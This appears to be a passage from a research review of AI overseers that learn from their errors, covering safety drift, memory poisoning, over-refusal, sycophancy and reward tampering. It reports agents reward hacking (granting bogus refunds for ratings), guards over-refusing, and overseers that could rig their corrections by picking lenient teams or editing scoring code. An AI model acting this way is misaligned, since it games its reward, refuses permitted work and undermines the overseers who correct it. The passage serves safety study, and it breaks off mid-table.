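Each round begins when Sangfor's security staff confirm a failure and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training cases, half harmful and half harmless. Many of these cases differ only in the intention behind the request. Other software checks the labels and keeps the cases that the current guard classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus a sample of easier ones.

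The system then trains a new guard from the original base model on everything it has kept from all rounds so far. If a round goes badly, the company can discard it without affecting later versions. The system releases a new version only if it scores at least 95% on the new threat and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. (These are F1 scores of the more common kind.)

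The guard improved greatly, with no obvious loss elsewhere. Its score on one kind of misinformation rose from 21.6% to 99.0%. Scores on the new threats are high partly because the system doesn't release versions that score poorly. But scores also rose, from 71–82% to 92–97%, on three sets of attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from other researchers' work and did not use in training. On six general safety benchmarks, five scores rose slightly and one fell by 0.2 points.

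Over-refusal is a common but not inevitable side effect of learning, and in some cases the updates reduced both kinds of error. The original guard caught only 42.6% of harmful requests about gambling and blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. After the relevant update, it caught 98.9% and blocked 1.5%. On another threat, an update cut the share of harmless requests it blocked from 66.9% to 1.7%, while it kept catching almost all the harmful ones.

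Practice on easy cases mattered here too. When Ming and colleagues left those cases out of the gambling update, the guard did worse on both counts, catching 89.9% of harmful requests and blocking 8.8% of harmless ones. This fits the results from VERA, where a judge that practised only on new cases caught fewer critical ones than a judge that had never changed. It also suggests that as an overseer learns from its errors, developers should keep training it on cases it already gets right, including kinds of case that the latest feedback doesn't cover.

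This process still requires people to spend about two hours on each new threat. The whole update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats over the two months and passed the other to the security team after failing twice. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor or did the work there as interns, so an independent test would be valuable.

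Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard*'s method, which learns only when an input looks unusual. The method learned nothing about two kinds of misinformation because they looked like ordinary text. Sangfor finds such gaps mainly through its customers.

### Who supplied the correct answers?

The studies differ a great deal in where the error signal came from.

| Study | What learned | Who or what identified the errors |
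|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A guard | A language model trained or prompted to classify harmful responses |
| Xu and colleagues | A judge | Voters on Chatbot Arena, or people who verified the private cases |
| Choi and colleagues | A guard's memory | A language model from a different family than the guard |
| Le and colleagues | An agent's policies | The same language model that ran the agent |
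| Ming and colleagues | A guard | Security staff, with language models writing and checking the training cases |
| Jwa and colleagues | A judge's instructions | The judge itself, with no correct answers |

People's judgments are not always the right ones for an overseer. Votes on Chatbot Arena show which answer people liked, and people may well prefer a helpful answer to a justified refusal. This could partly explain VERA's losses on safety, though Xu and colleagues did not test it. They suggest instead that repeated practice on difficult ties may have caused the losses.

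A language model's verdicts can be a good enough substitute for benchmark labels in some settings. When Choi and colleagues replaced their reviewing model's verdicts with the benchmark's own labels, the guard's final score on the chat streams changed by at most 1.6 points. However, the streams also paired every harmful request with a matching harmless one. This pairing was important for avoiding false refusals, and real traffic doesn't arrive in such pairs.

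Their guard also held up fairly well when the researchers poisoned its memory. Even at the highest level of poisoning they tried, no more than 2.5% of harmful requests got through, compared with 2.1% with a clean memory. False refusals were the bigger problem, rising from 10.8% to as much as 32.1%, but they returned to normal once the system gave less weight to entries that nobody had vetted.

Jwa and colleagues tried to improve a judge without giving it any correct answers. The judge compares two responses, then compares them again in the opposite order. If its verdict changes, it must have been wrong at least once, so it reconsiders the case and revises its general instructions. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this raised accuracy from 62.9% to 67.6% on one benchmark and from 80.8% to 83.6% on another.

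Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't find mistakes the judge makes consistently. On the first benchmark, the original judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped in about 20% of cases, but gave the same wrong verdict in both orders in about 27%. By this rough estimate, more than half of the cases it got wrong in at least one order never triggered any learning.

Experiments can also make learning look easier than it would be in practice. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a judge that updates its instructions from feedback, but in the test that feedback came from a dataset's reference answers instead of users' reactions. *PromptOps* notes that real feedback is sparser, slower and noisier, and that people often disagree. The same caution applies to most of the evidence here, apart from Sangfor's deployment.

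Errors that affect a whole category of cases may be especially likely to spread from teacher to learner. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 experiments in which small models learned to answer factual questions or decline to answer. When an AI judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer but did not apply the error more widely. But one judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model it trained refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem. The experiments did not test overseers, but an overseer that learns from an AI judge could plausibly pick up a blind spot in the same way.

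## Can learning from ordinary experience make an AI system less safe?

Learning from ordinary experience can make an AI system less safe, even when nobody attacks it or gives it wrong corrections. AI agents that stored lessons from harmless tasks became more likely to carry out harmful ones, and training on harmless examples has made many language models less safe. These are cases of drift, an unintended change in behaviour that builds up over successive updates. Most of the experiments tested agents that act rather than overseers that judge, so it is unclear how much of the effect applies to overseers.

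### Lessons from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn through memory, with no change to the model's weights. After each task, software condenses what happened into a short lesson and stores it. For each new task, it retrieves the three most relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's prompt.

The agents collected lessons only from harmless tasks, such as multi-step jobs on websites or chores in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the share of harmful tasks they carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The average rise was about 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 8 on the household benchmark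 and 3 on another web benchmark. Some of the individual rises are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why all 21 rose.

Lessons also make the prompt longer, and a longer prompt can affect a model whatever it contains. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and added an equal amount of detail to the agent's general instructions. The table shows the share of harmful BrowserART tasks that five models carried out. (In this version the agents kept collecting lessons as they worked, so the figures differ slightly from those above.)

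| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions made little difference, so most of the change must have come from what the lessons contained.

Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons were about completing tasks. Some described steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Others were general routines, such as opening something and putting an object inside. Continuing is nearly always the right choice on a harmless task, so an agent that stores its successes collects plenty of advice on how to finish a task and almost none on when to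 stop.

In some of the cases, the lesson had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let the agent complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. Depending on the model, this explained up to 17% of the cases on BrowserART and between 18% and 39% on the household benchmark. These cases are less worrying because the agents had become more competent, not more willing to do harm, though the resulting harm is the same.

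When the agents kept learning as they worked, the share of harmful tasks they carried out rose quickly and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. Retrieving more lessons at a time increased this share, even though each lesson was harmless by itself.

Agents in real use also receive harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added lessons from 50 harmful tasks. The agent's behaviour got even worse when these lessons recorded it carrying out the tasks. Records of refusals largely prevented the rise in harm, even when mixed with records of the agent complying, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too many. Membrane, the guard that learns from notes, had a similar drawback when it learned to catch more attacks.

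### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Besides changing through memory, an agent can retrain its own weights, build its own tools or reorganise its own workflow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined all four kinds of change and found safety problems with each.

A coding agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software problems and storing in memory the strategies it had used. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

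Software tried different workflows for an agent and kept the one that did best on coding problems. The agent then refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%. The chosen workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was sometimes also the most harmful.

The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Agents built a tool for one task, then reused it in a riskier one, and acted unsafely in 65.5% of the tests on average. That figure measures how risky the agents' tools were, not how much less safe the agents had become.

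Agents that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually, over about 200 training steps, but memory could cause a much more sudden change. In one simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored the ratings it received. The researchers tested it on the same kind of work every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

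This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the objective was meant to capture. The simulation covered one scenario with ten test queries, so it can't show how common such collapses are. It does show that a long good record may give no warning of one, since a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong with this agent.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 misleading histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, reassurance had worked well in the past, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Across seven models, agents given these histories behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, while agents without them never did. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show that misleading memories can make agents behave unsafely, but not how often such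 memories would form.

### Comparing an agent with an unchanged copy

An agent can behave worse later for reasons unrelated to learning, such as harder tasks or chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave the same tasks to an agent that updates itself and to a copy that does not. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and similar data. The updating agent first did ordinary tasks and received feedback. Depending on the experiment, it could change its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. The researchers then switched off updating and tested both agents on new tasks, checking for problems such as privacy violations and invented facts.

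The updated agents behaved unsafely in 316 of the 720 final tests (43.9%), and the unchanged copies never did. The gap is so wide because Das and colleagues used software that rewrote each task up to five times to find versions on which the updated agent failed and the copy stayed safe. This is a good way to find possible failures, but it can't show how common they are.

A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the software tried. The updated agents failed on 1,105 of these 3,435 versions (32%), and the copies failed on 833 (24%). On 756 versions, only one of the two agents failed, the updated agent on 514 and the copy on 242. So updating did more harm than good overall, but when the two behaved differently, the updated agent was the safer one about a third of the time. This gap in failure rates is probably still wider than it would be in ordinary use, because the software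 was looking for versions that made the updated agent fail.

The updated agents also completed more of the final tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for the copies. A user watching one of them would have seen real improvement and might never have come across the tasks on which it had become less safe. For example, one agent built a tool that removed private details only when asked, instead of by default.

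Das and colleagues also tested AI oversight by having a separate monitor read the written reasoning of agents based on Kimi K2.5, one of the three models in the study, and look for risks that the agent had not resolved. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. A flawed tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning shows no sign of risk, and the monitor caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its tools, compared with about 90% when it had changed its instructions or memory.

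Drift in the agents can therefore lead to more harmful actions getting past an overseer, even if the overseer never changes. Suppose the coding agents that the imaginary reviewer monitors drift as GPT-4o did on BrowserART, and their harmful actions rise in the same proportion, from 200 to 270. If the reviewer still misses 20% of them, it will let through 54 instead of 40.

### Drift through weights

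Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's safety training even when all the examples are harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported a drop of about 55 percentage points in a model's refusals, according to *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026). According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that the most damaging harmless examples were those the model represented internally with numbers similar to those for harmful data.

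Very little training can make a model less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments with two versions of a Llama 3 model that had resisted every attack in a test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against one version and 85.7% against the other. The models' other skills declined much less, so a developer who tested only those skills could easily have missed the loss of safety.

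An overseer that learns from its errors would go through many such updates. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied how to keep a model safe through a series of updates, and used a measure of drift called VISAGE. The idea behind it is that a model can pass a safety test and still be close to failing. The researchers therefore shift the model's weights slightly in 100 random directions and test how well it resists attacks after each shift. If *S*(*α*) is the percentage of attacks that succeed after a shift of size *α*, then

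VISAGE = the average of 100 − *S*(*α*),

leaving out any shifts after which every attack succeeds. If 20% of attacks succeed on average, the score is 80. The drift after *t* updates is the original model's score minus the current model's score:

drift(*t*) = VISAGE(original) − VISAGE(after *t* updates).

To find out which training examples do the most damage, Bach and colleagues started with 15,000 harmless examples and calculated how strongly each would push the model's weights, a quantity called the gradient norm. They then trained copies of two models, each on 3,000 examples, and varied how those examples were chosen.

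| Training examples | Qwen 2.5: drift | Qwen 2.5: attacks that succeed | Llama 3.1: drift | Llama 3.1: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 2.1% | 0 | 3.2% |
| Medium push | 13.0 | 5.8% | 8.4 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 21.5 | 12.7% | 14.9 | 9.8% |
| Strongest push | 29.7 | 18.4% | 18.8 | 15.1% |

The examples with the strongest push did the most damage to safety. Many had nothing to do with safety and asked for very short answers, such as a category name, from models that normally answer at length. Bach and colleagues think such examples pull a model back towards its state before safety training. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the direct evidence is modest.

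Leaving out these examples made attacks succeed much less often. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 on four subjects in a row, attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time on average after ordinary training and 10.2% after training only on examples with a medium push. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3%. The models learned the subjects about as well as with ordinary training, but training took 51% more computation.

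This fix may suit an overseer less well. Correcting a confidently wrong overseer probably requires a strong push, so the filter might throw out the mistakes the overseer most needs to learn from. Bach and colleagues did not test this. Sangfor didn't need a filter when it trained its guard on a mixture of mistakes and easier cases.

### Do overseers drift in the same way?

An agent has to stop doing its job to refuse a request, whereas blocking is part of an overseer's job. An overseer can store a correct block as a success, so its memory need not contain only advice to proceed. The lessons that Zhao and colleagues studied therefore probably harm agents more than similar records would harm overseers.

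Fine-tuning may also affect a model's judgement less than its actions. *DataShield* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Their internal representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models had become more inclined to comply. If this holds generally, a model could lose much of its willingness to refuse and still recognise harm when asked to look for it.

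Hossain and colleagues tested this more directly, with less reassuring results. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of the prompts before fine-tuning and none after. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from 5% to 15%, but its harmful answers also rose, from 5% to 10%.

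The test was small, and software scored it by looking for words that signal a refusal. This is an odd way to test a guard, which normally outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and it may explain why LlamaGuard seemed so poor at the start. Granite Guardian stopped giving usable answers rather than becoming lenient, and even a basic check would reveal that. A larger test of WildGuard, scored by another guard, is more convincing. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 17.1% afterwards.

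These guards also weren't learning from their errors, because the training examples had nothing to do with telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Among the overseers that did learn from their errors, Xu and colleagues' judges got worse at safety questions, while guards more often became too strict. How an overseer drifts seems to depend heavily on what it learns from.

### Would a memory full of approvals make a reviewer lenient?

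Suppose the imaginary reviewer stores all its decisions, and after 10,000 actions its memory holds 9,800 approvals and 200 blocks. It might become more likely to approve actions, by analogy with the agents that stored their successes. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested it on a reviewer of AI agents.

In the closest experiment, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline refund, warranty or insurance request, and three very similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The researchers varied whether the past cases deserved approval under the policy and whether they were recorded as "approve" or "deny". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the following shares of requests.

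| Past cases shown | Requests approved |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Rightly approved | 40.0% |
| Rightly denied | 32.1% |
| Wrongly approved | 76.7% |
| Wrongly denied | 6.4% |

Changing only the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points on average. But the facts of those cases had the opposite effect. Cases that plainly deserved approval made the new request look weaker, because a complaint about ten minutes of hot water seems minor beside a flat with no water at all. DeepSeek therefore approved less often when shown rightly approved cases than when shown no past cases, and much more often when shown wrongly approved ones.

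If reviewers of coding agents respond similarly, the few wrong approvals in memory are a greater danger than the large number of approvals overall. The 40 harmful actions that the imaginary reviewer approved are only 0.4% of its stored approvals. But when an agent tried a similar action, a search for similar cases would tend to find them, and the reviewer would read that it had approved an action like it before.

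Stronger models might resist this. Three other models also followed the recorded decisions, but Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect on DeepSeek also almost disappeared when the past cases were less similar to the request. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong only reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points.

Past cases could still mislead the strongest models. When software retrieved similar cases with correct decisions, Opus's agreement with human judges fell by about 20 points and Sol's by about 15. The tests used close calls, which are probably rare among coding agents' actions. Still, a memory can make a good reviewer worse even if every entry is correct and the reviewer becomes no more lenient.

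A reviewer with no lasting memory can also see its earlier verdicts if it handles many cases in one conversation. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), 12 models judged code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The usual verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons, and in about 29% of those involving code. Fifty earlier verdicts had about the same effect as five. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the shifts, so it is better evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones than that approvals lead to more approvals. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each case.

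Another experiment found the opposite of approval drift. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise because, once a judge has rejected a weak proposal, the other 29 include a slightly higher share of strong ones. Even if nothing else contributed to the gap, the results would give no sign that one approval made the next more likely.

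A reviewer with frozen memory can still drift if another company supplies its underlying model. In *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers replaced the model behind a judge with a newer version, as a supplier might do without telling anyone. The judge became slightly more lenient on all five scoring criteria. Its users could easily have mistaken this for an improvement in the systems it judged.

### How much drift can developers prevent?

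Reminders only partly solve the problem. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must make its own decision, the share of requests that produced harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. That was still far above the 0.6% before the agent had any memories. A safety reminder in the redesigned workflow helped even less, reducing the rate from 83.1% to 77.5%.

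Changes to the training have worked better. Hossain and colleagues added a training penalty for changing the internal numbers a guard uses to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. With this penalty, Granite Guardian still refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning, and attacks on WildGuard succeeded 3.6% of the time, less often than before any fine-tuning. The penalty helped LlamaGuard less. WildGuard also became slightly worse at handling requests about physical harm, which the researchers attribute to a lack of such examples in the data they used to calculate the penalty.

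Some safety mechanisms may also survive ordinary training without repeated repairs. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes an extra layer that helps a model tell harmful inputs from safe ones. During further training on harmless examples, the best cut-off between the two moved at first and then settled in all six combinations of model and data. The researchers updated only the last five original layers, so more extensive training might do more damage.

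Memory can also improve safety if it stores the right lessons. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites EchoSafe, a system that uses memories to adapt its safety decisions to the situation, but does not treat it as a general guarantee. The guard built by Choi and colleagues offers stronger evidence. It learns from both missed attacks and wrongly refused requests, whereas the drifting agents mostly stored advice on finishing tasks.

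## What if the error signal itself is wrong or can be influenced?

If an overseer's error signal is wrong, the overseer can learn from every correction and still get worse. Some corrections are wrong. Others come mostly from people who dislike being blocked, which pushes the overseer towards leniency. The overseer, or an agent it checks, may also influence which corrections the overseer receives. Researchers and companies have seen each of these problems in AI systems, though mostly in chatbots and coding agents rather than overseers.

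### Mistaken corrections

A few wrong corrections among thousands can do a lot of harm if they all concern the same kind of case, though they may do little if they are scattered. Concentrated errors led one of the small models that Yue and Vance trained with an AI judge to refuse questions about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. In their experiments, a model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, nothing for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know". Answering therefore scored better on average than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

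To confirm the cause, the researchers copied a judge's verdicts on all 750 training questions and changed only those on the model's twelve correct answers about former states, 1.6% of the total. A Llama model refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals it had known before training when all twelve answers were marked correct, and 90% when all twelve were marked wrong. With verdicts copied from a stricter judge, marking just four of the twelve wrong raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

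The model also treated the two kinds of question more differently than the judge did. One judge rejected 84% of the model's right answers about former states and 46% of its right answers about present-day ones. After training with that judge, the model refused 89% of the questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones. When the researchers prevented it from replying "I don't know", the model named about 95% of the capitals it had refused to give, so it had not forgotten them.

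More judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same right answers. Under a majority vote of five judges, one model still lost credit for 85% of the category and another for 95%. Grading against an official answer key also rejected 37% to 39% of right answers on one set of questions, because it only checked whether the wording matched. These errors affected all kinds of question, and in four of six training runs one model ended up replying "I don't know" to everything.

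If a dozen corrections wrongly condemned routine database changes, a reviewer of coding agents might similarly start blocking all such changes. This is still a guess, because Yue and Vance used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions. Their one task about refusals is closer to an overseer's work, but the judges' errors there were not concentrated in particular categories, so it left the question open.

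Wrong corrections can also remove good rules from written instructions. Wahi used human reviewers' verdicts on contract clauses to improve an AI system that checked contracts, but the software that loaded the verdicts reversed some of them. The model that rewrote the system's instructions then deleted correct compliance rules so that the system would agree with the faulty record. Wahi argues that automatic improvement selects changes that fit such errors rather than averaging the errors out, because any change that agrees with a wrong label raises the score. The evidence is one engineer's field report, based on small sets of test cases, but the reasoning applies to any system that keeps whatever change scores best.

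### Complaints from people who were blocked

Corrections can mislead an overseer even if nobody makes a clerical error. Suppose, as before, that users contest 25 of the imaginary reviewer's 200 blocks, and that 15 of those 25 were wrong. If the reviewer learns to allow everything that users contested, its false alarms fall from 40 to 25. But it also starts allowing ten harmful actions, so its misses rise from 40 to 50 and its miss rate from 20% to 25%. The complaints stop, so the team thinks the reviewer has learned from its mistakes.

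Meta found a similar bias when it trained a chatbot on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which scores another model's answers, to predict which Meta AI replies users would give a heart emoji. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

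They then trained three versions of the chatbot, with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on predicted hearts. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The paper's introduction describes these gains as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the results section reports that both scores fell. Helpfulness fell more with the larger weight, and safety fell by a similar amount in both weighted versions.

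An overseer that learned from its users' reactions would probably face a stronger version of this bias. A chatbot refuses only occasionally, but blocking is a large part of an overseer's job, and hardly anyone reacts positively when a reviewer stops their work.

User ratings also played a part in a well-known failure at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

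The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

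OpenAI's tests gave little warning. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none that it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company relied on the users' response. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that has learned to get good ratings will tend to do well in them. A developer would make the same mistake by training an overseer on complaints and then counting complaints to see whether the overseer had improved.

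Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Other evidence suggests that ratings are not the main source of sycophancy in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training. Preference training, which uses pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage began, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were later. The largest later rise, from 81.8% to 93.5% in one model, followed a stage that rewarded answers that software could check.

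These results are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because Yang and colleagues did not study what happens when a company adds live user ratings to the training of a finished product. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why results might differ. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those that earn high rewards, so the effect depends on what raters like. For an overseer, the sycophantic answer is approval, which someone waiting for an agent to finish a job will usually like.

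### Choosing who gives the correction

In these cases, the signal was biased whatever the system did. It can also be a problem if the system's own choices affect the signal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that must learn what counts as good performance while already trying to perform well. Such a system starts with several possible reward functions, which are rules for scoring its behaviour, and its experience determines which it adopts.

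Suppose a company scores an overseer by either a strict or a lenient standard, and the overseer has to ask a team which one applies. It can ask only one team, and it adopts whatever answer it gets. It will score 6 under the strict standard and 10 under the lenient one, which forgives more mistakes. The safety team says "strict" with probability 0.9, and the product team says "lenient" with probability 0.9. The expected scores are:

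- if it asks the safety team, 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4
- if it asks the product team, 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6

An overseer that maximises its expected score will ask the product team regardless of which standard is right, because the right standard is not part of the calculation. To an observer, though, it looks like a good learner, since it asks for guidance and follows it.

The general formula works the same way. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let *h* be a complete history of what the system does and observes. *P*(*h* | π) is the probability of that history under the policy. *P*(*R* | *h*) is the probability that the system ends up with reward function *R* after that history, and *R*(*h*) is the score that *R* gives it. The value of the policy is then

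*V*(π) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*(*h*).

A policy can raise this value by scoring better under a given reward function, which is what the designers want, or by making reward functions that give higher scores more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the system's choices cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols, the average

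*E*(π) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*

must be the same for every policy, and this must hold from every point in the process, not only from the start. Otherwise the process is riggable. If *S* is the strict standard and *L* the lenient one, asking the safety team gives an average of 0.9*S* + 0.1*L*, and asking the product team gives 0.1*S* + 0.9*L*. These differ, so the overseer's learning process is riggable.

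A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change. Let μ stand for one way the world might be, and let *P*(*R* | μ) be the probability that *R* is the right reward function in that world. The process is uninfluenceable if, for some fixed choice of these probabilities,

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ *P*(*R* | μ) *P*(μ | *h*).

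The system's actions can then affect only *P*(μ | *h*), its beliefs about which world it is in. The average of those beliefs over everything the system might observe equals the beliefs it started with, whatever policy it follows. This makes *E*(π) the same for every policy, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The overseer's process would be uninfluenceable if both teams looked up the same written standard and always reported it correctly. Asking either team would then reveal the standard without affecting it.

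A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose each team is equally likely to say "strict" or "lenient", independently of the other. The overseer expects a score of 8 whichever team it asks, so it can't push the average towards leniency. But the teams disagree half the time, and then the standard depends on which team it asks. Armstrong and colleagues use an example from chess to show how harmful this can be. A program normally earns a reward by winning, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the program can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. The chance that a white win is rewarded is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still gains by switching, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

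A riggable process can also lead an overseer to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every standard. Suppose that asking the product team lowers the overseer's score by one point under either standard. It would still ask that team, because it would expect 8.6 instead of 6.4, even though asking the safety team would give a higher score under both. It would accept a penalty of up to 3.2 points to ask the product team. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

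A system may also avoid learning. Suppose the overseer treats the two standards as equally likely until it asks, and can predict that both teams would say "strict". It expects a score of 8 if it never asks and 6 if it does, so it doesn't ask. In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent collected the banker's money without asking either of them. It valued this at 4.9 points, but the correct reward function valued it at −0.1.

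They propose tying the reward function to what would have happened without the system's influence. In their example, an agent told to follow whatever message somebody will put in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If it must instead follow what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own message achieves nothing. Similarly, the company could decide in advance that the right standard for the overseer is the one the safety team would give. The expected score is then 6.4 whichever team the overseer asks, so it gains nothing by asking the product team.

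This remedy requires the company to settle much beforehand, including which team should decide and what counts as asking that team. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while the system is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Nearly any overseer that users can correct as it works meets that condition. However, a riggable process does harm only if the system can affect who corrects it or what they see, and if something rewards it for doing so. A reviewer that decides which cases to refer to people, and which people to ask, has a lot of opportunity to influence its corrections, while a guard that learns from a list of failures compiled by security staff has little.

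### Tampering with the reward

Choosing a lenient teacher is a form of reward tampering, which means influencing the process that produces the reward or error signal instead of doing the task better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several ways to do it. A system might change the code that calculates its reward, influence the feedback that people use to update that code, or give the code false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS to appear to have arrived. An overseer could do the same by editing its own scoring file, steering disputes to a lenient team, or making its missed harms harder to report.

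Their main example is a simulated agent that should collect diamonds but not rocks. By mistake, its first reward function pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or change the function's settings itself. If *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and *Θ*ₜ the settings at that time, an ordinary agent maximises

Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₜ).

It can increase this sum by changing the later settings, so the best plan is to make both rocks and diamonds pay and collect both. An agent at time *k* could instead judge all future states by its present settings, and maximise

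Σₜ *R*(*S*ₜ; *Θ*ₖ).

Changing the later settings no longer increases the score directly. But the agent may still have an incentive to preserve its current settings, because it will later act on whatever settings it has then. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider two versions of this design, along with two designs that learn the intended reward.

| What the agent maximises | What it does in the example | Main difficulty |
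|---|---|---|
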